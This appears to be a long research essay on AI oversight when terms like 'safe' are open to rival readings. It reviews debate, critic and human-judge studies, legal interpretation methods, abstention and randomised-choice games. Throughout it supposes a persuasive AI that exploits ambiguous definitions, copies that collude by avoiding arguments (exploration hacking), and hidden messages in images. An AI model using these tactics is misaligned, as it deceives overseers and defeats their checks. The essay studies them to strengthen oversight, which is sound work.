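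In the main comparison, the critic raised the judge's score by about 14 to 16 points on three of the five pairings and made almost no difference on the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said instead of just summarising it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of rebuttal produced no measurable improvement.

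Neither condition seems to apply to an open concept. A critic can show that a program is faulty by giving an input on which it fails, and the judge can work through that input. But when the critic says that the controller has no override, the judge can confirm this in a minute and still not know whether the controller is safe. And if a question has no right answer, nobody can measure whether the critic is better than the judge at answering it.

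### Human judges

The year's best-known result with human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead questioned a single AI adviser arguing for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. When the researchers combined the judgements of several people who had read a debate, giving more weight to confident answers, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

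This is encouraging, although 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started lower. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but didn't reliably help most of the other models.

In the experiment, each debater had to keep to a fixed general position on the topic, so that the two couldn't exploit ambiguous language and end up expressing the same view in different words. This was a reasonable way to test cleanly whether debate corrects false beliefs, but it also removed the behaviour that makes an open concept exploitable.

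Judges may also know which answer the system would give. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a language model that they knew was usually, but not always, right. The model answered three of the four questions correctly. After talking to it, participants were right 71% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its answers.

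Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not significantly raise their overall accuracy, but it made them defer to the model less. Talking to the model multiplied the odds they gave to its preferred answer by about three, compared with about five for people who hadn't read both arguments. Those who had read both also did better on the questions the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

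In a second experiment, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) say in the published version that these results cover only simple methods and reveal little about the promise of oversight in general. For open cases, the drop in deference may be the most useful finding, because evaluators can measure how far a judge moves towards the system's preferred answer even when no correct answer exists.

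### Rhetoric with an opponent present

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, also used a measure that doesn't depend on the right answer. They generated debates about short detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote the speeches of one side, sometimes the truthful one and sometimes not, to add length, jargon, fallacies or repeated appeals to information introduced early. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a culprit.

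The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Only about 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulative side. They chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

This doesn't quite show that an opponent fails to protect the judge. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never got to answer the rhetoric. They also kept only rewritten debates that had shifted the verdict of at least one AI judge, which may make the effect larger than usual.

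Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the gap, because there were only four stories and each kept the same order throughout. The truthful side may have spoken first in the easier stories.

### What known answers leave out

All of these trials used questions with known answers, which the researchers needed to measure accuracy. The results therefore show whether an opponent helps a judge find an answer that exists, but not whether an opponent would point out a rival reading that matters, or whether a judge who saw both readings would choose between them without being swayed by who argued better. Holland and colleagues point out that even a correct verdict does not fix how a debater frames true evidence.

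The experiment with toxicologists and invented food additives could test this by having a weaker AI argue against the persuader on half of the files. If the opponent protects the judge, verdicts on those files should depend less on which side the persuader takes than verdicts on the other half.

### Agreement instead of debate

Some researchers think it is a mistake to make the systems adversaries. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have two models that start with different answers look for the specific premise or step that divides them. After each exchange, either model may adopt the other's answer. A weaker judge reads the discussion and decides. On expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate, which is about as accurate as guessing between two answers.

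Having two models look for the crux of their disagreement is attractive for open concepts because it can show the panel exactly what it has to decide. For example, the models might report that they agree on every measurement and differ only over whether "safe" requires an override. But the method also encourages them to keep going until they agree, so they might settle the meaning of "safe" between themselves. The judge, who tends to accept an agreed answer, may then approve that meaning without noticing that the models chose it.

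Both models can settle on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap". When the question involves an open concept, nobody could detect the trap by checking the answer afterwards. The method also assumes that the models are honest, and a persuasive AI may not be. A safer version might stop the models as soon as they find a crux that depends on the meaning of a word.

### Whether two copies would contest a shared advantage

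In debate, too, one model often plays both sides, as it did in a study by Kenton and colleagues. The two copies might not contest a definition that benefits them both.

Within a single debate, no definition can benefit both sides, because the critic gains exactly what the other side loses. If mentioning the override would cut the share of the judge's votes for "safe" from 80% to 60%, the critic gains 0.2 by mentioning it. Once the critic has tried this, training will reinforce it. Rules that let both sides do well weaken this incentive. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic.

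An interest outside the debate could change this. Suppose the model favours a loose reading of "safe" because that reading makes people more likely to approve its later work. Both copies might then avoid the argument about the override, and training can't reward an argument that neither makes. Buhl and colleagues call it exploration hacking when a model avoids trying strategies so that training won't reinforce them, and they say nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably.

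One proposed test is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that the pair wasn't leaving good arguments unused. It isn't conclusive, since a debater that has been avoiding an argument might keep avoiding it.

Even if the copies don't favour any reading of "safe", they could also overlook the override because they learned the word from the same data. Research on panels of AI judges gives indirect evidence that such similarity matters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 judged a debate and discussed it. When one judge disagreed with the other two and was right, it gave up its answer 25.8% of the time. When the dissenting judge was wrong, it switched to the right answer only 17.7% of the time. In panels that mixed different models,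 the figures were 18.7% and 25.8%, so dissenting judges were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to give up a right one. The judges in the mixed panels were also assigned different personas, which may explain part of the difference.

An opponent from another developer would probably share fewer blind spots with its rival and have less reason to protect it. But if the same standard of "safe" will later apply to that developer's models, the opponent may also benefit from a loose standard.

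## Fixing the meaning before the case arrives

In a debate, the panel chooses its reading of "safe" after someone submits a controller, when both sides know which reading would help them. The panel could instead decide earlier whether people must be able to stop a safe machine. A year before anyone submits a controller without an override, that question would draw little interest, and nobody would have a product that depends on the answer.

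### Rewriting rules until interpreters agree

Developers already train models on written principles. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using such principles. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted 56 of the principles Anthropic had published for its Claude models. They asked five open-weight models whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the 56, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations.

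The researchers tried two remedies from law. One was to tell the models acting as judges how to interpret the principles. The researchers wrote twelve instructions based on courts' rules of interpretation, such as keeping to the text or following the rule's purpose, and tested them on five of the most disputed principles and 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction, but no single instruction worked for every principle. For the principle that a response must show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, only one of the twelve did more good than harm.

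The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. A single model played twelve interpreters, each following one of the instructions, while a smaller model reworded the rule to bring them together. If a share p of the interpreters say that a reply complies, their disagreement is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when they all agree and 1 when they split evenly.

One rule originally required a response to "minimize overall threats to humanity". Its average disagreement over the 5,000 test conversations was 0.413, about what one dissenter out of twelve in every conversation would produce. The reworded rule, "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", scored 0.033, equivalent to a lone dissenter in about 8% of conversations. The other four rules started between 0.265 and 0.345 and ended between 0.016 and 0.096.

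These are large reductions, but a new wording can increase agreement by changing what the rule requires. The rule on torture originally required the model to "discourage and oppose" it, while the new version only forbids promoting or condoning it. A recipe for lentil soup clearly satisfies the new version, but people could disagree about whether it satisfies the original. Some of the improvement probably comes from conversations like this, which have nothing to do with torture.

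Seven people compared the old and new rules, and most thought the best revisions kept the original meaning. They were less happy with a simpler rewriting method, which turned a rule about long-term risks to humanity into a demand that every response include an original song or rhyme promoting safety. Interpreters would agree on whether a response met that demand, but the rule had lost its original meaning.

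### Agreement on the wrong reading

Suppose the panel refines "safe" into "fails no more than twice in a million hours". Every member can apply this test, so they no longer disagree, and they pass the reliable controller without an override. Under the old wording, half the panel might have objected, and the split would have shown that the case was open. By adopting the new wording, the panel has decided the case in the persuader's favour without anyone noticing there was a choice.

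He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee the reading the rule's author intended. Interpreters may also agree because they share a habit, and all five of the study's models leaned towards broad readings by default. Caputo quotes the researchers behind Constitutional AI, who warned that a very general principle leaves interpretation to the AI system, whose training data presumably shape the result. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a similar danger when a judge asks a chatbot for the ordinary meaning of a word. The answer looks like a fact about usage and can push aside the rival readings the parties are arguing about.

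Consistency protects a panel from being talked into a new reading. If the reading stays fixed, the verdict on a given controller can't depend on what the persuader wants. An evaluator can check this by reversing which verdict benefits the persuader. But the persuader can still read the definition before choosing which controller to build. The models that rediscovered historical loopholes in real regulations also had the full text.

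It therefore makes sense to learn from disagreement before removing it. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, did this at the technology company Cisco. They wrote long definitions of three kinds of harmful content, including one of over 300 lines for harassment. When two models disagree about a conversation, an AI system finds the passage that caused the disagreement and drafts an amendment, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. In the best comparison, disagreements between two models about whether someone intended harassment fell from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 conversations. The method needs models from different developers, because models from one family share biases and may agree even when the text is unclear.

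Three leading models still disagreed in 191 cases under the long definitions. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample by hand and found that most were genuinely ambiguous, with each model citing a different provision of the same document. A longer document gives everyone more provisions to cite. These were also ordinary chatbot conversations, whereas a persuader would design cases to fall between two provisions.

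Long definitions also shift the work of applying them from people to models. Three people who had the full definition of non-violent crime disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, while three models disagreed on 84. Berlin and Swanda argue that people can't keep so much detail in mind and fall back on intuition. A panel might end up approving a definition that only models can apply, with amendments that an AI system drafted. If that system gains from a loose definition, it could persuade the panel to adopt one before any case arrives.

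Adding rules may even weaken existing ones. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, took 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. They asked six models to judge conversations against one rule at a time, and then against a whole set. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent to try giving a 10-year-old melatonin for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke the rule on regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given all 57.

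When the models judged two rules together, their verdicts conflicted with their verdicts on the separate rules in roughly 10–30% of conversations. With all 57 rules, they conflicted in 40–80%. Some of this increase could come from the number of separate questions. A judge that raises a false alarm on 1% of questions will raise at least one in 44% of conversations if asked 57 separate questions. But that doesn't explain why the models also became more lenient on individual rules. For each model, the verdicts on 65–79% of the rules shifted significantly, almost always towards leniency. If a panel puts "must have an override" into a long document, its judges may treat it as one consideration among many.

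Liao and colleagues reduced the problem by having one AI system search for conversations that divided the judges while another amended the rules. The two best resulting sets of rules made judgments consistent on 18% and 21% of new test conversations, and inconsistent on 4%. Both sets stated which rules take priority. This kind of search prepares a panel better than a sample of ordinary cases does, because a persuader will also search for cases that divide the judges. It will still miss cases that only the persuader can invent.

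### Recording a reason with each verdict

A panel can let its past verdicts fix a term's meaning, as courts do, instead of writing a definition. The danger is that the meaning can drift from one verdict to the next, as the ethics board's run of approvals illustrated. Which later cases a verdict covers depends partly on the reason the panel records for it.

The philosopher John Horty worked this out in 2011 in his reason model of precedent. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, illustrates it with the example of a passenger who wants to bring a crocodile on a plane. A precedent has three parts: the facts X, the outcome s, and the reason R that the court gave. The facts are factors that each favour one side, and R contains one or more of the factors that favour s.

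The decision ranks R above every factor for the other side that was present in X, separately or together. Any longer reason that includes R outweighs them too. A later court may decide either way as long as its decision doesn't reverse a ranking that an earlier one established.

Suppose the panel certifies a controller that fails rarely and gives warning before it fails, although it has no override. If the panel records the reason as "it fails rarely", it ranks rare failure above the lack of an override. The next controller also fails rarely and has no override, but gives no warning. The missing override is the only factor against this controller, and the panel has already ranked that factor below rare failure, so the panel has to certify the controller.

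If the panel had instead recorded "it fails rarely and gives warning", it would have ranked only that combination above the lack of an override. The panel could then reject the next controller, which doesn't have both properties, without contradicting itself.

A third controller fails rarely and gives warning, but it works right beside people. That danger was never weighed against anything in the precedent, so the panel can cite the danger as a reason to refuse, which lawyers call distinguishing a precedent.

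| New controller (none has an override) | If the reason was "fails rarely" | If the reason was "fails rarely and gives warning" |
|---|---|---|
| Fails rarely, gives warning | Must certify | Must certify |
| Fails rarely, gives no warning | Must certify | Free to decide |
| Fails rarely, gives warning, works beside people | Free to decide | Free to decide |

The difference grows with the number of factors. Suppose the first controller had five features in its favour, so that later controllers could have any of 32 combinations of them. If the panel's reason mentions one feature, the panel has to certify the 16 combinations that include it, provided there is no new drawback, but only one combination if the reason mentions all five.

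A persuader therefore benefits from short reasons for approvals and long reasons for rejections. The panel should write its own reasons rather than copy them from the persuader's argument. A cautious panel would list every favourable feature when it approves and as few unfavourable ones as it can when it rejects.

Even a well-written reason may not last. Mullins describes how later courts narrow a precedent by adding facts the first court never relied on. Under English law, employers once weren't liable when one employee injured another, but the House of Lords narrowed this rule by reading the old cases as covering only employees engaged in the same activity. Mullins shows that if courts can do this without limit, the recorded reasons stop binding anyone, and only the facts and outcomes matter.

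Narrowing an old reason would help a panel that had recorded an approval too broadly. But a persuader could narrow the reason for a rejection in the same way, by pointing out that the rejected controller also worked beside people. Mullins would treat such narrowing as a limited form of overruling. A panel could adopt that view and require the same formalities for narrowing an old reason as for reversing an old verdict.

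The model also takes the list of factors as given. If the panel decides that giving no warning counts against a controller, rather than being one less thing in its favour, it can reject the controller in the middle row of the table whatever reason it recorded. When something is unprecedented, such as a change to gut bacteria that parents pass on to their children, somebody first has to decide whether it is a factor at all.

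### Reading unclear words against the drafter

Contract lawyers have long dealt with parties who choose their words carefully and then argue about what they mean. Under a rule called *contra proferentem*, courts interpret an ambiguous term against whoever drafted it. The usual example is insurance, where the company writes the policy and the customer can only accept or refuse it. Henry (2017), in *An Analysis of Interpretation of Insurance Contracts*, counted 44 US states that had adopted special rules for interpreting such contracts by June 2014.

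Courts disagree about how strong the rule should be. Leib and Thel (2015), in *Contra Proferentem*, ask whether the rule is only a tiebreaker or a stronger tool of policy, and cite cases on both sides. A Florida court would apply it only if ordinary methods of interpretation left the ambiguity unresolved. A federal court in New Jersey refused to consider any evidence of what the drafter had meant by "sudden", however conclusive.

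This matters for open concepts because *A Theory of Insurance Policy Interpretation* points out that insurance provisions are "in a sense always ambiguous". If a rule read every trace of ambiguity against the insurer, the insurer would lose every dispute. Likewise, a panel that read every unclear word against the AI system would approve almost nothing new.

The rule should encourage drafters to write clearly, but its effects are hard to predict. Boardman notes in *The Unpredictability of Insurance Interpretation* that the rule assumes judges can push insurers to rewrite bad terms. According to *Insuring Understanding*, insurers are often willing to keep unclear wording once a court has said what it means, because they can then rely on the court's interpretation, even though the customer still can't understand the policy. Horton adds in *Flipping the Script* that courts have struggled to explain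 why they have the rule, and that some states were beginning to abandon its strict form. Some courts had refused to let customers sue as a group because the company's contract was too ambiguous, so the company benefited from its own unclear drafting.

In AI oversight, the persuader is a kind of drafter, since it designs the controller and may propose how to read "safe". If open cases were decided against the persuader, it would lose most of what it gains by choosing one. It would do better to add an override, or to ask for a ruling before building anything. The main drawback is that an honest innovator would lose the open cases too.

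Resolving doubt "against the persuader" creates another problem if it means against whatever the persuader currently wants. If the system would gain from an "unsafe" verdict on a competitor's controller, the panel would have to read the same word the other way, so its verdict would depend on the persuader's interests. A system could also exploit this by pretending to want the opposite of what it wants. A panel could avoid the problem by always resolving doubt against certification, whoever benefits.

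### When the wording is satisfied and the purpose isn't

Some taxpayers arrange their affairs to obey every word of the law and still defeat its purpose. Many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the tax authorities cancel the tax advantage of such an arrangement. Canada adopted one in 1988 and the United Kingdom in 2013. The British rule applies only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, and the tax authority must consult an independent panel before using it.

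These rules do little about open cases. In *Canada Trustco* (2005), Canada's Supreme Court held that the taxpayer gets the benefit of the doubt when it is unclear whether an arrangement is abusive. The British test has a similar effect, since an open case is one on which reasonable people could disagree. Reading against the drafter instead makes the party that created the doubt lose.

An anti-avoidance rule is more useful when the purpose settles a case that the wording seems to allow. The airline that banned changes to basic economy tickets had a policy whose wording seemed to leave ways round the ban, and Claude Opus 4.5 stopped looking for them once the policy stated its purpose. A panel could similarly write down why it requires an override and refuse any controller that satisfies the wording but defeats that purpose.

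Such a rule makes the law less certain. In 2011 the barrister Graham Aaronson reviewed the question for the British government and advised against a broad rule, because it could discourage sensible tax planning. He recommended a narrow one aimed at abusive schemes. The authorities do use it. The British panel's first published opinion, in 2017, went against a scheme that rewarded employees with gold. But it is hard to know how many schemes the rule has prevented, because people don't report schemes they decide not to try.

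American tax law also encourages disclosure. Since 2010, the penalty for a transaction with no economic substance has been 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer didn't disclose the relevant facts. Developers could similarly penalise an AI system more heavily if it wins with an unusual reading without pointing it out. This would only work if somebody eventually noticed the reading.

### Ruling on the word without seeing the case

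The panel could also divide its work so that the people who decide what "safe" means never hear from the persuader. This is a proposal, and no known experiment has tested it against a persuasive AI system. It might work like this:

1. A clerk with no stake in the outcome turns the submission into general questions, such as "Can a machine be safe if nobody can stop it?"
2. A definition panel receives that question mixed in with 19 others and answers all 20, with reasons. Nobody tells the panel which question is live or who would benefit from each answer.
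3. An application panel hears the arguments and decides whether the controller meets the definition. It can't change the definition, but it can send back another question.

The persuader can still argue about failure rates and whether the controller fits the definition, but it can't change the definition to suit the controller.

Panelists may be able to guess the case from the question. Toxicologists asked about heritable changes to gut bacteria will guess that somebody has made an additive that causes them, and probably that somebody wants to sell it. The other 19 questions help hide the real case only if they are equally strange. The clerk also has a lot of influence through the choice of wording. "Can a machine be safe if it never needs human intervention?" describes much the same controller but sounds far more appealing. The clerk could put the question to two separate panels in different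 words. Different answers would suggest that the case was open.

The definition panel may also miss something important because it doesn't know the case. A panel that ruled on "vehicle" without hearing about the truck in Fuller's war memorial would probably keep it out of the park. The application panel therefore needs to be able to send questions back, though each question reveals a little more about the case.

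Some indirect evidence supports the idea. He and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people chose rules for AI systems without knowing how the rules would affect them. The study concluded that this made them more concerned about fairness and more willing to protect the worst-off. But the panellists here may have no personal stake in the rules, and the danger is that somebody else persuades them. The OpenAI debate team's question-definer, who ruled on wording without seeing the debate, is a closer match, though the questions were physics puzzles with correct answers.

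The proposed experiment with toxicologists could test the separation. One group would decide what "safe" means and apply it to each additive while the AI argued for one side. A second group would apply a meaning that a separate panel had already settled. If separation works, the second group's verdicts should depend less on which side the AI took.

### The case that isn't on the list

The main objection to all these designs is that adding definitions doesn't remove open texture, because the words in the definitions are open-textured too.

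Suppose the panel has ruled that every safe controller needs an override. The persuader submits a controller whose stop button sends it a request to stop, which it obeys 99 times out of 100. The panel must now decide whether that button counts as an override. If the panel defines an override as something that always stops the machine, the persuader can submit a controller that always stops, but only after finishing its current task. Even when a definition settles nearly every case, a system that can generate hundreds of designs may find one that the definition leaves unsettled.

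Fixing a rule's meaning in advance can also lead to bad decisions. Hart warned in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that it makes the rule predictable by prejudging cases that nobody knows anything about yet. A definition of "safe" from the age of steam might have required a person to stand beside every boiler, which would have excluded automatic safety devices that work better than people do.

Even so, advance rulings make the persuader's task harder. Settling seven of ten independent yes-or-no questions about "safe" leaves it eight combinations of answers to choose from instead of 1,024. The rulings also force it to make weaker arguments. If the panel has already ruled that a safe machine needs an override, the persuader has to pay for a button and argue that a button which sometimes does nothing is an override. That is harder than arguing that a very reliable machine doesn't need one. The panel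 can also check the argument against its ruling, which it wrote when nobody had anything to gain.

Recording the purpose helps more than lengthening the list. If the panel wrote that it requires an override "so that an operator can stop the machine whatever the controller does", then the button that only sends a request fails the requirement, although nobody had thought of such a button. The controller that finishes its task before stopping probably fails too, but the panel may have to think about it if stopping halfway would be more dangerous.

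Some controllers will still raise questions that the panel can't answer from the definitions or their purposes. The panel will have to decide those cases as they arise, but it can set in advance what happens to a controller while its case is open.

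## Withholding approval from open cases and limiting the model's choice

The simplest default is that a controller stays uncertified while its case is open. The panel abstains, ruling the case neither in nor out, and everyone knows beforehand what follows. A persuader then gains nothing by finding a gap in the record, provided the panel recognises the gap.

### Approving only what resembles past approvals

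One way to abstain is to draw the concept narrowly from the start. In Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a boundary that is simple but admits as few cases as possible. Suppose someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category, while 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" fits these answers but would also admit 1,000,001. "Prime numbers between 3 and 19" also fits, and adds only 7, 11 and 17. A list of the four numbers is narrower still, but it can't provide new examples.

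Yudkowsky's other example is an AI that has seen five burritos and five other objects, and has to make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. The simplest rule that separates the two groups won't exclude poison unless one of the other objects was a poisoned burrito, and an example with one poison may not teach the AI to avoid a different one. A conservative concept excludes poison because none of the five burritos contained any. Likewise, a conservative concept of "safe" would require a human override, because every approved controller had one.

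Past approvals also share irrelevant features. If every approved controller happened to be grey, somebody has to say that the colour doesn't matter. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate the dilemma with a system that learns from 10,000 screwdrivers. If its concept is too loose, it may produce extremely tiny screwdrivers because they are cheap, but if its concept is too tight, it can't make any, since it can't copy a past example exactly. Taylor and colleagues say it isn't yet clear what counts as a reasonable conservative concept.

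Taylor and colleagues suggest admitting only what is "unambiguously positive". In the terms used here, the panel approves x only if f(x) = "in" for every admissible extension f. The panel would certify controllers that fail at most twice in a million hours and approve nothing in the region where the extensions disagree. Taylor and colleagues also discuss "Knows What It Knows" learning, in which a program keeps every hypothesis that still looks plausible, answers only when they all agree, and otherwise asks a person. This method can guarantee no serious mistakes and a limited number of questions, but only if one of the initial hypotheses is correct.

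A persuader will still look for the worst thing that counts as conservative, as Yudkowsky warns. A panel that certifies controllers with up to 2 failures should expect many that fail exactly twice. That is a much smaller problem than a controller that fails 5.9 times. Yudkowsky also suggests flagging anything outside the boundary so that a person can check it, but then the persuader can try to persuade that person.

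Christiano (2016) doubted that conservative concepts need special work. With a good enough judge, a system that can recognise a definite burrito will make definite burritos, because those reliably earn the reward. The judge can also be thorough. If it checks 1% of outputs and puts 50 times as much effort into each as the system put into making it, checking adds only 50% to the total effort. This seems right when the judge rewards only definite cases. But if the system can persuade the judge to reward open ones, it has no incentive to stay with definite ones, and extra effort can't settle what "safe" means for a machine that nobody can stop. So the caution probably has to be built into the judge's rule for giving rewards.

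Other researchers would rather extend concepts to new cases than withhold them. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) introduces Armstrong's aim of having an AI extend a concept sensibly to new situations, as physicists did with "mass" after special relativity. This would keep the useful new cases, but somebody would still have to choose when several extensions are equally sensible.

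### What a formal guarantee covers

There is a mathematical version of abstention that allows for an adversary. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, study a selective classifier, a program that may decline to classify some cases. They assume that a true rule f exists, that f belongs to a known class of rules, and that it stays the same throughout. Their algorithm works like this:

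1. The learner receives n past cases, each with its correct label, and finds a rule h in the class that fits them all.
2. An adversary who knows everything, including f and h, chooses n new cases of any kind.
3. The learner looks at the whole batch and searches for another rule in the class that agrees with h on every past case but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the new ones.
4. It withholds a verdict wherever the two rules disagree, and searches again among the remaining cases. When no such rule is left, h decides the rest.

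With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new cases that the learner gets wrong and the share of ordinary cases that it withholds are both at most

ε* = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ),

if the learner sets ε to this value. The number d, called the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class of rules is, and equals 1 for a single cut-off. With 10,000 past cases and δ = 5%, the bound is about 5.4%. With 100 past cases it is about 43%, so a panel with a short record would get little comfort from it.

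Seeing the whole batch is essential because an adversary who finds one mistake can repeat it, and each copy looks ordinary by itself. In an experiment with handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues made thousands of slightly altered copies of letters that a classifier had misread. An existing selective classifier, which decided letter by letter, got the copies wrong, but a simple version of their own method, which compared the batch with the training data, did well.

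In this theory, an error is a verdict that differs from f. Past use alone doesn't determine f for an open case, so it can't show that a verdict on that case is an error. The error bound still holds for every admissible extension in the class, because the algorithm learns about f only through the past labels and so produces the same output whichever extension is supposed to be the true one. If ε is 5%, no such extension would reverse more than 5% of the batch's verdicts, whether or not any one extension is correct.

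The algorithm needs a class that contains the true rule. If the class contains only cut-offs in the failure rate, it leaves out any rule that also demands an override. The algorithm will then pass the very reliable controller that has no override, and will do so without warning. The labels also have to stay fixed. Goldwasser and colleagues note that if the law changes between training and use, the true rule may change too, and their theory doesn't cover this. A persuader who changes how judges use "safe" causes the same kind of change.

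A persuader could also exploit the permitted 5%. Suppose h puts the cut-off just below 6 and the persuader submits 100 controllers. If 30 fail 5.9 times, the algorithm finds a stricter cut-off that fits the record and withholds all 30. If only five do, it stops searching and certifies them. UK AISI makes the general point that learning theory treats the remaining failures as random, while a sufficiently advanced system could choose them. If the panel follows precedent, the persuader may need only one certified controller.

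The algorithm can withhold a verdict on every unfamiliar case. The share of a new batch left without a verdict is at most the share for ordinary cases plus the distance between the two kinds of batch, a number from 0 to 1. If 40% of the new designs are unlike anything in the record, the panel may get no verdict on any of that 40%.

### If 40% of useful designs are open cases

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 useful controller designs a year, and 400 of them are open cases.

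Refusing all 400 open cases takes few resources and gives the persuader little opportunity to influence decisions. It loses 40% of the value if all designs are worth the same. But the open cases are the most novel designs, and if they are worth twice as much as the others on average, refusal loses 57%.

Delaying approval loses less value than refusing it. If each design would stay useful for ten years, a one-year wait loses a tenth of the value of 400 designs, or about as much as refusing 40 of them. The wait is worthwhile only if something can settle the case in that time. A year of trials can reveal a failure rate but not whether "safe" requires an override, so the panel would have to spend the year deciding that.

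Slower human review keeps most of the value but takes a lot of experts' time. If three experts spend two days each on every open case, 400 cases take 2,400 working days, or a year's full-time work for about 11 people. A panel of four reviewers would decide about 147 cases a year and fall further behind each year, until the delay amounted to refusal. It would do better to sort the cases by the question they raise. If the 400 designs raise only 20 different questions about "safe", the panel could spend 30 working days on each question, for a total of 600. Unlike refusal, review also exposes the experts to the persuader's arguments.

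These totals leave out some harms. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that abstention can hurt people when the withheld verdict would have been correct, that it can fall more heavily on some groups than on others, and that it gives designers an excuse not to collect better data. A panel could easily go on refusing one kind of controller for years because refusing is less work than studying it.

### Who has to make the case

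Abstaining is never quite neutral, because it has consequences of its own. An uncertified controller stays switched off, but if the panel is deciding whether to recall a controller that thousands of factories already use, abstaining leaves it running. A persuader that gains from the status quo would then want the case to look open, and could argue for the stricter and the looser reading at once to make it look that way. It seems sensible to choose the default by asking which mistake people could undo. For example, a food company can still sell an additive after a year's delay, but nobody can reverse a change to gut bacteria once parents have passed it on to their children.

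The panel also has to decide what the persuader must show. If the persuader only has to show that approval is compatible with past use, it wins every open case. It loses every open case if it has to show that past use requires approval, but it will then start arguing that open cases are settled. "Settled" also has borderline cases, so the panel can't use a definition to decide whether a case is settled. It could instead give the file to two separate groups and see whether they disagree.

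Any such rule is harder to keep when refusal is expensive. Suppose a good controller is worth £1 million to the public and a bad one does £50 million of damage. Certifying a controller makes sense if the chance that it is bad is below about 2%. If a good controller is worth £5 million, the limit rises to about 9%. A persuader can therefore put a doubtful feature into a very valuable design so that the panel is reluctant to refuse it. The panel should ask how much it would cost to add an override to the same design. If the answer is £50,000, the panel should treat that amount, rather than the £5 million, as the cost of caution.

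Blanket refusal can also be a mistake. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that handing some kinds of decision to a moderately misaligned AI can be rational if it is accurate enough or can do enough that people can't, but that handing over every decision requires near-perfect alignment. This favours abstaining where a bad approval would be disastrous and accepting some exploitation where the stakes are low.

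### Making the choice random

Even a careful panel leaves the system free to choose among all the outputs the panel would approve. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) examines this freedom. A programming task or a request for research advice usually has many good answers, and a system with its own aim could always pick the one that serves that aim without anyone being able to fault any single answer. Taylor and colleagues describe an extreme case, where a system that makes pictures of cats hides encrypted messages in the least significant digits of the image. A checker without the key can't tell these pictures from ordinary ones, however intelligent it is.

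Since inspection may fail, Pfau and Irving want training to make the choice random. They propose a zero-sum game between two AI systems, Alice and Bob:

1. Bob picks a rule that labels some outputs "evil", and doesn't show it to Alice.
2. Alice produces an output.
3. If the rule doesn't label her output evil, she wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce a similar output that scores about as well and that his rule doesn't label evil.

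Bob doesn't need to know what Alice secretly wants. Suppose ten programs would earn full marks. If Alice always submits the same one, Bob labels it evil, produces another and wins every time. If she picks each of the ten equally often, he can win at most nine times in ten, because his rule has to leave at least one good program unlabelled. If she favours any program, his chance rises above that, so the game gives her a reason to choose evenly.

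An even choice is useful only if enough of the choices are harmless. Pfau and Irving therefore make a symmetric-solutions assumption, that near every bad output there is a good one with a similar visible reward. A program with a hidden security flaw, for example, usually has a twin without the flaw. It follows that at least half of Alice's outputs are good. (Strictly, each bad output needs a good twin of its own. If nine bad programs shared one good twin, an even choice would be good only one time in ten.)

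A probability of one half gives little protection against a single dangerous program, but more against an aim that depends on many outputs. If a plan needs hidden flaws in ten programs, and each flaw has an independent one-half chance of succeeding, the plan works about once in a thousand attempts.

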